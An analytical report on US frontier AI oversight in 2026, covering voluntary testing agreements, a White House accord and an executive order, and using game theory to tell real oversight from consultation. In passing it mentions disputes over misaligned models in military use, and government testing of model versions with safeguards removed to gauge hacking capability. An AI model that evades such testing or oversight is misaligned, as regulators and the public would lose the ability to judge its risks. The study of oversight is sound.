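# Do AI Developers and the US Government Share Goals on Frontier Model Safety?

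## The claim that AI companies and Washington share safety goals

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, a handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Congress has not required these developers to let outsiders test models before release, so federal oversight relies largely on voluntary arrangements. Officials and executives defend this approach by saying that both sides want the same things. Critics respond that companies' interest in selling products differs from the government's interest in protecting the public, and that voluntary arrangements leave every decision with the companies.

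Joseph Alm, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, made the official case on 6 August 2026 on a panel at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. He said senior officials had been "aggressive about their engagements" with AI executives, to ensure that the two sides were "working closely in this space and there's not a drastic misalignment". Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication that covered the panel, also paraphrased him as arguing that more frequent talks with executives would do more to prevent security crises than regulation would. One reason he gave was that even the smartest people do not know where the technology is going, so the administration did not want "the bureaucrats to define this space".

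Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further after a White House meeting on 29 September at which six companies signed a set of voluntary safety commitments (the accord). "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety," he told reporters (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He reasoned that the industry builds technology both to make AI safer and to make it more capable, and that its members were "moving together as one".

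Alm's claim is more modest than Huang's. He described the absence of misalignment as something officials were working towards ("we are getting to that place"), and his account of how the companies changed suggests pressure more than a common purpose. He said they had been optimising their models for intelligence but now understood that policymakers "won't just sit by and let you make a Terminator factory". When a reporter asked how the government would stop a company from building something so dangerous, Alm replied that he knew of many tools but would not name them. An outsider therefore cannot tell how much of the new caution comes from agreement and how much from a threat, or whether the threat is serious. Huang made a broader claim but addressed an easier question, since a company can certainly work on capability and safety at once. The harder question is who decides when a safety fix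 would delay a launch.

The case for partnership is stronger than either of them made it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed that each side supply what the other lacks. Agencies have intelligence on foreign hackers and classified data on weapons, while companies have the models and much of the information about what the models can do. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, already evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Both sides also want to keep the Chinese government from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the companies have asked Washington for more help with this. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* defends voluntary promises as a stage on the way to regulation. Such promises can also gain some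 legal force before any statute exists, because courts in negligence cases may look to the industry's own best practice.

### What the critics answer

Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, gave the opposing view in a comment to NPR that Duball quotes. Pascal said that race dynamics drive developers to unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people", and that only legal liability, regulation and an end to those dynamics will reduce the risk. In this argument, developers gain from speed because the first company to offer a new capability wins customers and investment. If the model then helps someone attack a hospital or a power grid, most of the loss falls on people who had no say in its release.

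A company can weaken its safety commitments without acting in bad faith. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, says expressly that negligence is not the cause. A company that pauses loses ground to competitors that do not, and the temptation to weaken a promise grows with the money at stake. Executives who sincerely fear a catastrophe face the same competition. There is no particular reason to doubt the sincerity of Alm's partners, but it proves less than he suggests.

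Critics also object to the companies helping to set their own safety tests and judge the results. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compared them with Boeing, which does not decide alone whether its planes may fly, and with drug companies, which do not make the final decision on their own clinical trials. The companies also have a say in the wider rules. On the day of the accord, President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it after consulting the industry, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). In the same article, Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned placing so much faith in self-policing and said it was crucial that the leading companies' intentions be "well-aligned with the broader interest of the American public". His colleague Shri Narayanan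 viewed the accord more favourably, saying it balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety.

Companies bear some of the cost when things go wrong, which partly counters the critics' argument. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over a security incident that its models caused, as Duball reports. It is hard to say how much this makes them more careful because, as Anthropic also noted in its prospectus, it is unclear which laws apply.

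The other complication is that some of the industry's leaders have asked for stricter oversight than the administration wants. Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), compared three of their proposals:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that could block a model's release from its first day, on the pattern of the Federal Aviation Administration.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a standards body that industry would fund and the government would oversee. It would begin with voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition of access to the market. His model is FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves.
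- Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum under US leadership, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries and companies.

Trump, by contrast, continues to oppose federal legislation. The developers' proposals are partly self-interested. In a commentary for Brookings, a Washington think tank, one writer called Hassabis's plan "obviously self-serving" but still thought governments could use such standards for public purposes. Large developers already employ the lawyers and security teams that new rules would require, while smaller rivals may not. Even so, a chief executive who asks for an agency with power over his own company's releases is not simply resisting oversight.

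### Three meanings of "shared goals"

Some of the disagreement comes from the phrase "share goals", which can mean that two parties want the same outcomes, that they rank the risks in the same order, or that their incentives lead them to the same choices. Evidence for one of these is only weak evidence for the others.

Companies and officials almost certainly want the same outcomes, at least in the worst cases. Neither group wants an AI-assisted epidemic, a collapse of the power grid or a stolen model in the hands of a hostile state. But this is a weak claim, and it doesn't show that companies need no oversight. A chemical plant still needs a safety inspector even though its owner also hopes it will not explode.

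The evidence on whether AI companies and Washington rank risks the same way is mixed, but their lists of risks overlap. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for managing severe risks, covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and AI that improves itself, as CSET notes. The risk report that Trump's AI task force agreed in October to commission will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In December the task force and six companies agreed that recent discoveries in cryptography by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to a White House statement reported by The Jerusalem Post in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

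However, companies and officials can share a list of concerns and still rank them differently, which becomes clear when safety competes with another goal. The Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, traced the early 2026 clash between Anthropic and the Defense Department partly to differing views on how to handle unreliable or misaligned models in military use (CNAS, 2026). Some officials also see regulation itself as a danger. AFP, in *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), relayed a newspaper report that preventing overregulation was one purpose of the new task force.

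The claim is weakest on incentives, because two parties can want the same outcome and still choose differently. Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its finished model could help a criminal break into company networks, and a fix would take two months. The executives and the government's testers both want to prevent such break-ins. But the developer would lose sales during the delay, and if a rival is about to release something similar, waiting may do little to protect the public. The testers lose no sales by waiting, and they can ask whether every company should wait together. CSET describes this pressure in general terms, saying that companies may release models that cross their own risk thresholds because competitors, including Chinese ones, may do so anyway.

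Anthropic, for example, gave up a safety guarantee that had governed its new releases. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, quotes the company as saying that, with AI advancing so quickly, it did not feel "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were racing ahead. This explanation deserves some caution, since competition is a more flattering reason than reluctance, but it fits with Amodei's wish for a federal agency. A developer can want a result that it will not choose alone but would accept if the same rule bound its rivals. Thomas draws a similar conclusion and proposes that the industry write binding rules under government oversight.

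Not all of the government's incentives favour caution. Trump praised the executives in September for technology that would bring "unbelievable growth", and the Associated Press noted that investment in data centres had lifted the economy and the stock market. An Irish Examiner article, *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*, describes the same incentive in other countries, where policymakers hesitate to impose rules that might drive investment away. CSET suggests that officials may also prefer to keep some AI capabilities secret while they work out a response. The government would then share an interest in secrecy with any company that preferred not to disclose those capabilities for competitive reasons, and the public would learn less from both.

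So Alm could be right that developers and officials share goals, and the critics could still be right about safety. If both groups put speed first, they share a goal, but nobody is acting as a check. The practical issue is what happens when they disagree. In consultation, the government hears about a plan and the company decides. In cooperative oversight, the two normally work by agreement, but the overseer forms its own judgment and can impose consequences if the company ignores it. The tests for distinguishing the two arrangements are access, independence, consequence, disclosure and durability.

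### The parties involved

The companies involved differ from one arrangement to the next. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the accord. Nvidia is included mainly as the chip supplier. Microsoft did not sign it but has a testing agreement, a voluntary written arrangement to give government testers access to its models.

Those testers work at CAISI, a centre within the Commerce Department that conducts pre-deployment evaluations, which are tests by people outside the company before a model's release. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its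 British counterpart's. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has much more experience with hacking. CSET singled out the NSA and CAISI as the bodies that should explore how to protect model weights from theft.

Several White House offices have a say in AI policy. Michael Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross is the national cyber director. Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report that about six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited both men to co-manage CAISI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that has existed since October. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026),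 its other leaders are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Andrew Ferguson, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

Clayton and Cairncross handle the accord, and Michael is to build a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. In October, the four leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", a blunter message than Alm's in August. The warning suggests that officials did not trust entirely in common goals. Still, Stan reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

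Ferguson's main post is chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, so the commission is one of the few bodies discussed here that already have legal power over the companies' conduct. Its role in the administration's plans is unclear. Duball observed that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

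Congress could create an agency of the kind Amodei wants. It has before it the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which the Fortune commentator supports as a way to begin building independent institutions. But members remain deadlocked, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report on AI.

### Timeline

The administration's position changed during 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it turned away from its hands-off approach in April, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Axios, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, called May's testing agreements part of a sharp change. Security incidents that summer added to the pressure. CNAS (2026) saw the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as a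 sign that AI capabilities were advancing faster than the ability to control them. The deadlines in the last row of the table come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the Biden White House |
| Late 2023 | The Commerce Department sets up the US AI Safety Institute |
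| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic sign the first testing agreements |
| June 2025 | The institute becomes CAISI |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic and the Defense Department clash over military use of AI |
| April 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos Preview |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 (the June order), on voluntary federal access to some models before release |
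| July 2026 | The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident becomes public |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the accord at the White House |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| 3 December 2026 | The task force and the six companies set the accord's first deadlines, 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

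## What theory predicts, and how to tell oversight from consultation

### A release decision in numbers

The developer in the earlier example had a finished model that might help a criminal break into company networks, and a fix that would take two months. Illustrative numbers make it easier to see where the interests of the developer, the public and the government differ. Suppose that launching now instead of after the fix gains the developer $400 million and adds a 1% chance of $100 billion in harm. Suppose also that the developer would bear 10% of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest.

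The company's expected loss is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. It stands to gain $400 million, so it launches. But the total expected loss is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so the public would wait even if it counted the company's whole gain as a benefit to society.

Making the company pay for more of the harm would narrow the gap. If it bears a share s, its expected loss is s × $1 billion, which reaches $400 million when s is 40%. Above that share, a company that cared only about money would wait voluntarily. But a company cannot pay more than it has. One with $30 billion in assets could bear at most 30% of a $100 billion loss, so it would still launch. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper written at OpenAI, makes the general point that companies may give too little weight to catastrophes that would cost more than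 they could pay.

A government might count all of the harm but value an earlier launch at a further $800 million for strategic reasons, perhaps because it wants the capability before China has it. It would then weigh $1.2 billion in benefits against $1 billion in expected harm and, like the company, favour launching. Their agreement would not show that the public is protected, because the government may overestimate the strategic benefit. If that benefit is worth less than $600 million to the public, waiting would be better, but neither the company nor the government would have a reason to say so.

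The 1% is the shakiest of these figures, since nobody can measure the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Holding the other figures fixed, each party would prefer to wait once the added risk passed a certain level:

| Party | Benefit of launching now | Harm it counts | Waits if the added risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (no strategic benefit) | $400 million | All | 0.4% |
| Government | $1.2 billion | All | 1.2% |
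| Company | $400 million | 10% | 4% |

The company, the government and the public would all launch if the risk were below 0.4% and all wait if it were above 4%. Between 0.4% and 1.2%, the company and the government would both launch, exposing the public to a risk it would refuse. The two disagree only between 1.2% and 4%, so a long record of agreement may just mean that few releases have fallen in that range.

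### When companies would welcome a common rule

Much of the $400 million may come from beating a rival to market. Askell and her co-authors argue that safety can then become a collective-action problem, in which every company would be better off if all held back but each expects to do better by going ahead. To see how, suppose that two developers face the same choice and that the whole $400 million consists of customers one would take from the other. Each bears 10% of the harm from its own model. One company's results, in millions of dollars compared with both waiting, would be:

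| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| **Company waits** | 0 | −400 |
| **Company launches** | +300 | −100 |

Launching is the better choice whatever the rival does. But if both launch, neither takes customers from the other, and each is $100 million worse off than if both had waited. Both would gain from a rule that made them wait. Anthropic described this situation when it gave up its unilateral guarantee, and it is the best theoretical support for the claim that developers and the government want the same thing.

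Askell and colleagues find that a company is generally more likely to hold back if it trusts others to do so and has more to gain from mutual restraint. It also helps if the company would lose less when a rival cheats, gain less by cheating itself, and lose more when everyone cheats. In the table above, trust alone would not be enough, because a company certain that its rival would wait could still make $300 million by launching. An expected penalty of more than $300 million for launching early would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did.

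The argument fails if early launches mostly bring in new customers. If both companies launched early and each still gained the full $400 million, each would be $300 million better off than if both had waited. Neither would want a rule, and the harm would fall on outsiders. With these figures, developers want a common rule only if each one's gain when everyone launches is below $100 million. Executives' talk about racing does not show which case applies.

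Askell and colleagues acknowledge limits to their analysis. Being first may bring no great advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes. They assume that companies care only about profit, which they do not find plausible, in order to examine a bad case. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly also have more reason to cooperate than the table's one-off game suggests, although very rapid progress in AI would weaken that effect. They argue that drug companies do not race to the bottom in the same way because regulation, liability and the market already make those companies bear more of the cost of failures. They also note that even the nuclear industry's relatively successful self-regulation is backed by a government regulator that can impose sanctions.

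The government can also help by clarifying what antitrust law allows. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust action may deter developers from testing each other's models or agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Companies caught in a race would welcome clear guidance, but it would do nothing about harm that they are willing to let others bear.

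### How much a company's word can convey

The analysis so far assumes that everyone knows the risk. In practice the company knows more than the government does, and officials such as Alm rely on frequent conversations to close the gap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard account of what such conversations can achieve. It studies cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that are free to send, that nobody can verify and that bind nobody.

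In the usual version of their model, one party knows a fact and the other makes a decision. Here the fact is θ, how safe an AI model really is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The company knows θ. The government hears the company's report and then chooses a, the freedom it gives the company to release the model. The government wants a to match θ, so its loss is (a − θ)². The company wants somewhat more freedom, so its loss is (a − θ − b)², where b is the gap in interests.

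Exact reports are not credible if there is any gap between the company's goals and the government's. If the government believed whatever number it heard, the company would add b to the true figure and get the freedom it wanted. The government would expect this and stop believing the number. The company can still report a range for the model's safety, and the government then chooses the middle of that range.

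The company will report honestly only if it is indifferent between two neighboring ranges when its model falls on the border between them. At that border, its preferred freedom, θ + b, must lie halfway between the government's responses to the two reports. *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's graduate course at MIT (2024) derives this condition, which implies that each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. With N ranges, these increases add up to 4b × (1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)), or 2N(N − 1)b. The scale has length 1 and the first range needs some room, so N distinguishable messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

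Take b = 0.05. For three messages the expression comes to 0.6, which fits, and for four it comes to 1.2, which does not. The company can therefore send at most three distinguishable messages. Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992), in an article also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, computed the borders for this case:

| Message, in effect | True safety | Freedom the government gives |
|---|---|---|
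| "Dangerous" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Doubtful" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "Safe" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

The reports are much more precise at the bottom of the scale than at the top. The government learns a good deal when a company admits that its model is dangerous, but if the company calls it safe, the government learns only that the model is in roughly the upper half of the scale. Even so, the three messages cut the government's average loss by about 81% compared with hearing nothing, which supports Alm's approach if interests really are that close.

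With b = 0.3, two messages would need 1.2 units of a scale that is only one unit long. Only one message is possible, so the company says the same thing whatever it knows and the government learns nothing. This happens whenever b is 0.25 or more. Crawford and Sobel concluded that communication is more informative when the parties' preferences are more similar. Meeting cannot make their preferences more similar, and they can meet regularly without passing on any information.

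If a company wants approval regardless of the facts, its claim that a model deserves approval is uninformative. But Wolitzky describes results in which a speaker can still make credible comparisons, even when its interests differ widely from the listener's. A seller who only wants a sale can usefully tell a buyer which of two products is better. By analogy, a developer might credibly tell officials that its new model poses more of a cyber risk than a biological one, although they could not rely on what it said about the total risk. Wolitzky adds that it is unclear how robust these results are.

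The theory also assumes that the listener correctly discounts self-interested reports, which real people may not do. *Modeling Strategic Communication* (Crawford, 2017), a lecture on how people actually use messages, includes an alternative model in which talk can influence the listener even when interests are opposed. An official who trusted a developer too much could leave a meeting worse informed than before.

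A larger problem with applying the model to American AI policy is that Crawford and Sobel let the listener make the decision. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer makes the release decision, so even a perfectly informed government may be able to do little. If anything, then, the model overstates the value of consultation.

### What testing changes

Testing lets the government rely partly on evidence instead of the company's word. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with games of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. In these games, silence is suspicious. The company with the safest model proves that it is safe. The government then assumes that any company offering no proof has a less safe model, so the company with the next safest model has a reason to disclose too, and so on down the scale. This reasoning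 holds only if the government knows that the company has the evidence, so it fails if the company can plausibly say that it never ran the test.

Government testers do not have to wait for the company to volunteer information, and even a crude test can help a lot. With b = 0.3, talk conveyed nothing. A reliable test showing only whether θ was above or below 0.5 would cut the government's average loss by 75%, nearly as much as three messages did when interests were close. Companies may also gain. In this version of the model, both sides do better, averaged over all the possible facts, when the government is better informed, because a government that cannot tell safe models from dangerous ones treats them all alike. A developer with a safe model therefore has a selfish reason to want credible testing.

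The value of a test depends on how reliable it is and who chooses what to test. If the company picks the version of the model, the tasks or the time available, it has a new way to withhold information. A test also measures what a model can do under certain conditions, not the probability of a disaster, so the testers still have to use judgment.

### Capture and how to prove it

Good information is of little use to the public if officials decide in the industry's favour anyway. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually obtains the regulation it is under, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". ProMarket (2021), an economics publication, explains that influencing politicians takes organisation and money, and that a small group of producers with a lot at stake will organise more easily than millions of consumers who each have little at stake.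 Frontier AI fits this description well, with half a dozen developers on one side and the public on the other. Stigler's idea is now usually called "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he did not use the phrase in his 1971 article.

Safety rules can protect the public and established companies at the same time. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug approval, whose costs large firms can handle far better than small innovators. A federal agency like the one Amodei wants might make models safer and also shield Anthropic from newcomers. We would expect him to ask for one under either the collective-action argument or Stigler's theory.

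Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think scholars have been far too quick to accept stories of this kind. They define capture as the consistent or repeated diversion of regulation from the public interest towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone alleging it should do three things:

- state what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be wrong;
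- show that policy moved away from that and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry deliberately worked for the change, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

An industry's motive to capture its regulator does not prove capture, and neither does the fact that the industry benefits from regulation. In 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national regulator of railroads, because he expected it to grow friendlier to the railroads as it aged. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it records what one interested observer predicted, not what the commission did. A memo in which an AI lobbyist boasted of influence would be weak evidence for the same reason.

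In the release example, the government's extra $800 million might come from the companies' lobbying or from an intelligence agency's own view of China. Only the first would be capture, but the decision and the risk to the public would be the same in both cases, so an observer could not tell them apart from the outcome alone.

Most older theories of capture concerned rules that kept competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced, and this is closer to what critics of the AI industry fear. They also discuss cultural capture, in which officials come to see problems as the industry does, partly through repeated contact. Regular meetings with executives could have that effect without anyone acting improperly. But Carpenter and Moss ask for the same proof of cultural capture as of other kinds, including proof that the companies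 intended it.

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition exceptionally demanding, because the public interest is hard to identify. Engstrom (2013) observed that people can present virtually any policy as serving the public. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggested measuring government conduct against the intent of statutes, but Congress has passed no statute on pre-release testing of frontier models. Carpenter and Moss accept that their definition may miss some real cases of capture.

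The charge of capture in AI will therefore probably remain unproven, even if it is partly true. Capture may also matter less than it seems. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which makes regulation worse for the public than no regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces its benefits. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture is rare. If they are right, evidence of industry influence over CAISI would be a reason to protect its testers better, but not necessarily to close it.

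### Cooperation with sanctions behind it

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive regulation*, argued for combining persuasion with sanctions, whereas Stigler's theory might suggest that a regulator should keep its distance. They arranged a regulator's options as a pyramid. Conversation and advice form the wide base, and the regulator tries them first and uses them most. If a company does not cooperate, the regulator moves up to civil penalties, and then to criminal penalties or the loss of a licence. If the company starts cooperating again, the regulator relents. *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* calls their model "arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement to emerge in recent years".

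Regulators can persuade companies because they can also threaten severe penalties. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, wrote that regulators can speak more softly when they carry big sticks, but stressed that they need lesser sanctions as well. A regulator whose only sanction is to shut a company down will hardly ever use it, and the company knows this. In the release example, the company nets $300 million by launching early. If it thought it had a 50% chance of being punished, a penalty of a little over $600 million would make it wait. A $20 billion penalty would deter it less if it thought the chance was 1%, because the expected cost would be only $200 million.

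Of the theories, this one most favours officials who prefer talking to regulating, and it does not require the two sides to share goals. But it supports their approach only if they have stronger measures to escalate to. Alm's unnamed tools might qualify, because a sanction can work without the public knowing about it, as long as the companies know about it and find it credible.

Ayres and Braithwaite also worried about capture, since a regulator on friendly terms with a company may stop escalating. They proposed giving a third party, such as a citizens' group, a recognised role in the process. *Responsive regulation*, a later summary on Braithwaite's website, says that without a third party, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power". Carpenter and Moss would want proof of so strong a claim, but the remedy doesn't depend on proof and would do little harm if the fear is exaggerated.

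The approach is weaker for frontier AI because a regulator that starts gently and responds to misconduct assumes that the first offence will be survivable. That assumption is reasonable for a factory that exceeds its pollution limit, but less so for the release of a model that could cause irreversible harm. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. For the most dangerous models, the regulator would have to be able to escalate before release.

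### The five tests

These theories explain why friendly relations are hard to interpret. A regulator with effective sanctions seldom punishes anyone because companies comply early, while a regulator that is only consulted never does because it can't. Both arrangements produce meetings, compliments and joint statements. Five tests are meant to tell them apart.

| Test | What it asks | Observable sign |
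|---|---|---|
| Access | Can the overseer examine what it needs to, early enough to matter? | Testers get the final model before release, including a version without safeguards, with enough time to test it properly |
| Independence | Does the overseer form its own judgment, free of pressure from the company and from officials who want a particular answer? | Testers choose their own methods and have recorded a finding that the company or the White House disliked |
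| Consequence | Does ignoring a finding cost the company something? | A company delays, restricts or changes a release because of a finding, or pays a penalty for refusing |
| Disclosure | Can people outside both parties learn what the testers found and what the company did about it? | The overseer publishes its results, including the problems that remain unsolved |
| Durability | Does the arrangement last when one side would rather leave? | A company stays bound after a dispute, a change of administration or a rival's launch |

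Access and independence address the problem of cheap talk. Testers need independence from politicians as well as from industry. As the government's side of the release example shows, testers with no ties to industry could still work for people who had already decided to launch. The consequence criterion comes from the theory of responsive regulation. Disclosure lets third parties watch for regulatory capture. Durability matters most in a race, because a company has less reason to hold back if it expects its rivals to quit the arrangement when it suits them.

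Independence and consequence are the most important tests because they define the difference between cooperative oversight and consultation. An agency with full access but no influence over the outcome is still a consultant. An arrangement could fail the disclosure test and still be oversight, for example if an intelligence agency tested models in secret and companies had to act on the results. The public would have to take this oversight on trust, but testers have good reasons to keep some findings secret, such as instructions for an attack that still works.

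An arrangement can also pass a test on paper and fail it in practice. A legal power that officials have never used may still deter companies, or it may have no effect. A voluntary arrangement may constrain companies if they fear losing government contracts. Judging an arrangement therefore requires evidence of conduct as well as documents, especially from cases in which a company and its testers disagreed.

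### What counts as evidence

An event is evidence for cooperative oversight only if it is more likely under oversight than under consultation. The higher the ratio of the first likelihood to the second, the stronger the evidence. The numbers below are again illustrative, and others might reasonably choose different ones.

If an observer thinks an arrangement is equally likely to be cooperative oversight or consultation, a company's signature on a testing agreement should barely change that view. Companies would nearly always sign under oversight, say 95% of the time, but they would also sign 90% of the time under consultation, because signing would demand little of them. The probability of oversight therefore rises from 50% to 95 / (95 + 90), or about 51%. Five signatures would raise it only to about 57% even if each were independent evidence, and they aren't really independent, because companies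 watch one another.

Next suppose, again starting from even odds, that a company delays a release because government testers asked it to. Such delays might occur for 30% of releases under oversight and 3% under consultation, where a company occasionally agrees because the delay suits it. The probability of oversight then rises to 30 / (30 + 3), or about 91%. One delay is much stronger evidence of oversight than many agreements are, because it would rarely happen if the testers had no influence.

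The absence of a delay is evidence for consultation, but it is weaker evidence than a delay is for oversight. A release has a 70% chance of going out without a delay under oversight and a 97% chance under consultation, so one such release lowers the probability of oversight from 50% to about 42%. Ten in a row would lower it to about 4% if the releases were independent. That figure is probably too low, since a run of models with no serious problems would produce no delays under either arrangement. The most informative cases are those in which the testers found something serious and the company had a costly choice to make.

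Secrecy weakens this kind of evidence, because outsiders can only use the delays they hear about. Suppose testers and companies usually keep delays private, so an outsider has a 5% chance of learning of one under oversight and a 1% chance under consultation. If the outsider starts out 50% confident that the arrangement is oversight, hearing of a delay would raise that to about 83%, while hearing of none would lower it only to 49%.

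## What the agreements, the executive order and the accord require

Outsiders may never hear of a delay that a company and its testers agree to in private, but they can examine the written terms. The testing agreements let CAISI examine developers' models. The June order added a separate channel, led by national security agencies, for models with exceptional hacking ability. In the accord, six companies promised to check their own work. All of these arrangements are voluntary, but "voluntary" can mean that a company is free to stay out, to leave later, or to take part and ignore what it is told.

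### The testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in 2024. A spokesperson told Axios in May 2026 that both agreements were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". A memorandum of understanding (MOU) records what two parties intend to do and is usually not legally enforceable. CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May.

Much of what is public about the agreements' terms comes from *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a short announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. The announcement describes the agreements but does not reproduce them.

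The access it describes is fairly broad. CAISI can test a model before and after its public release, and do other research with the company. Developers "frequently" hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions matter because a finished model normally refuses to help with an attack, and a tester who sees only refusals can't learn what the model could do for someone who got around them.

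The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which should allow testers to use secret information about real weapons or weaknesses in real networks. Specialists from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of federal experts on AI and national security. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

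However, "frequently" describes a usual practice rather than a requirement. The announcement does not specify a minimum testing time or who chooses what to test, and it does not guarantee that CAISI will see the version the company releases. A developer could cut the testing time from four weeks to four days without breaking any term that CAISI has announced.

The purposes of the agreements include information-sharing, "driving voluntary product improvements" and helping the government understand AI capabilities and international competition in AI. Because improvements are voluntary, the company decides whether to fix a serious flaw that CAISI finds. The announcement mentions no duty to delay a release or respond to a finding, and no penalty for withholding a model from CAISI. The full agreements might be stricter, but that seems unlikely, because officials who had won the power to delay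 a release would have had good reason to mention it.

The announcement contains no promise to publish results either. Findings may still reach parts of the government outside the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), a White House office recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally.

The older agreements have lasted through a change of administration, which is some evidence that they are durable. But CAISI renegotiated them to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement does not list the changes, so readers cannot tell from it whether the new terms require more or less of OpenAI and Anthropic.

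### The June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it cannot impose duties on private companies unless some statute gives the president that power. The full text is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In section 3, which deals with frontier models, every duty falls on officials, while developers "would be able to" take part. The procedure works as follows:

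1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security, lead the development of a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities". The government also sets a threshold, and a model that passes it is a covered frontier model.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development passes.
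3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order sets no conditions on the later public release. The 30 days are counted up to the release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a period before release. The public may have to wait longer, and the order does not specify how long the partners have exclusive access.

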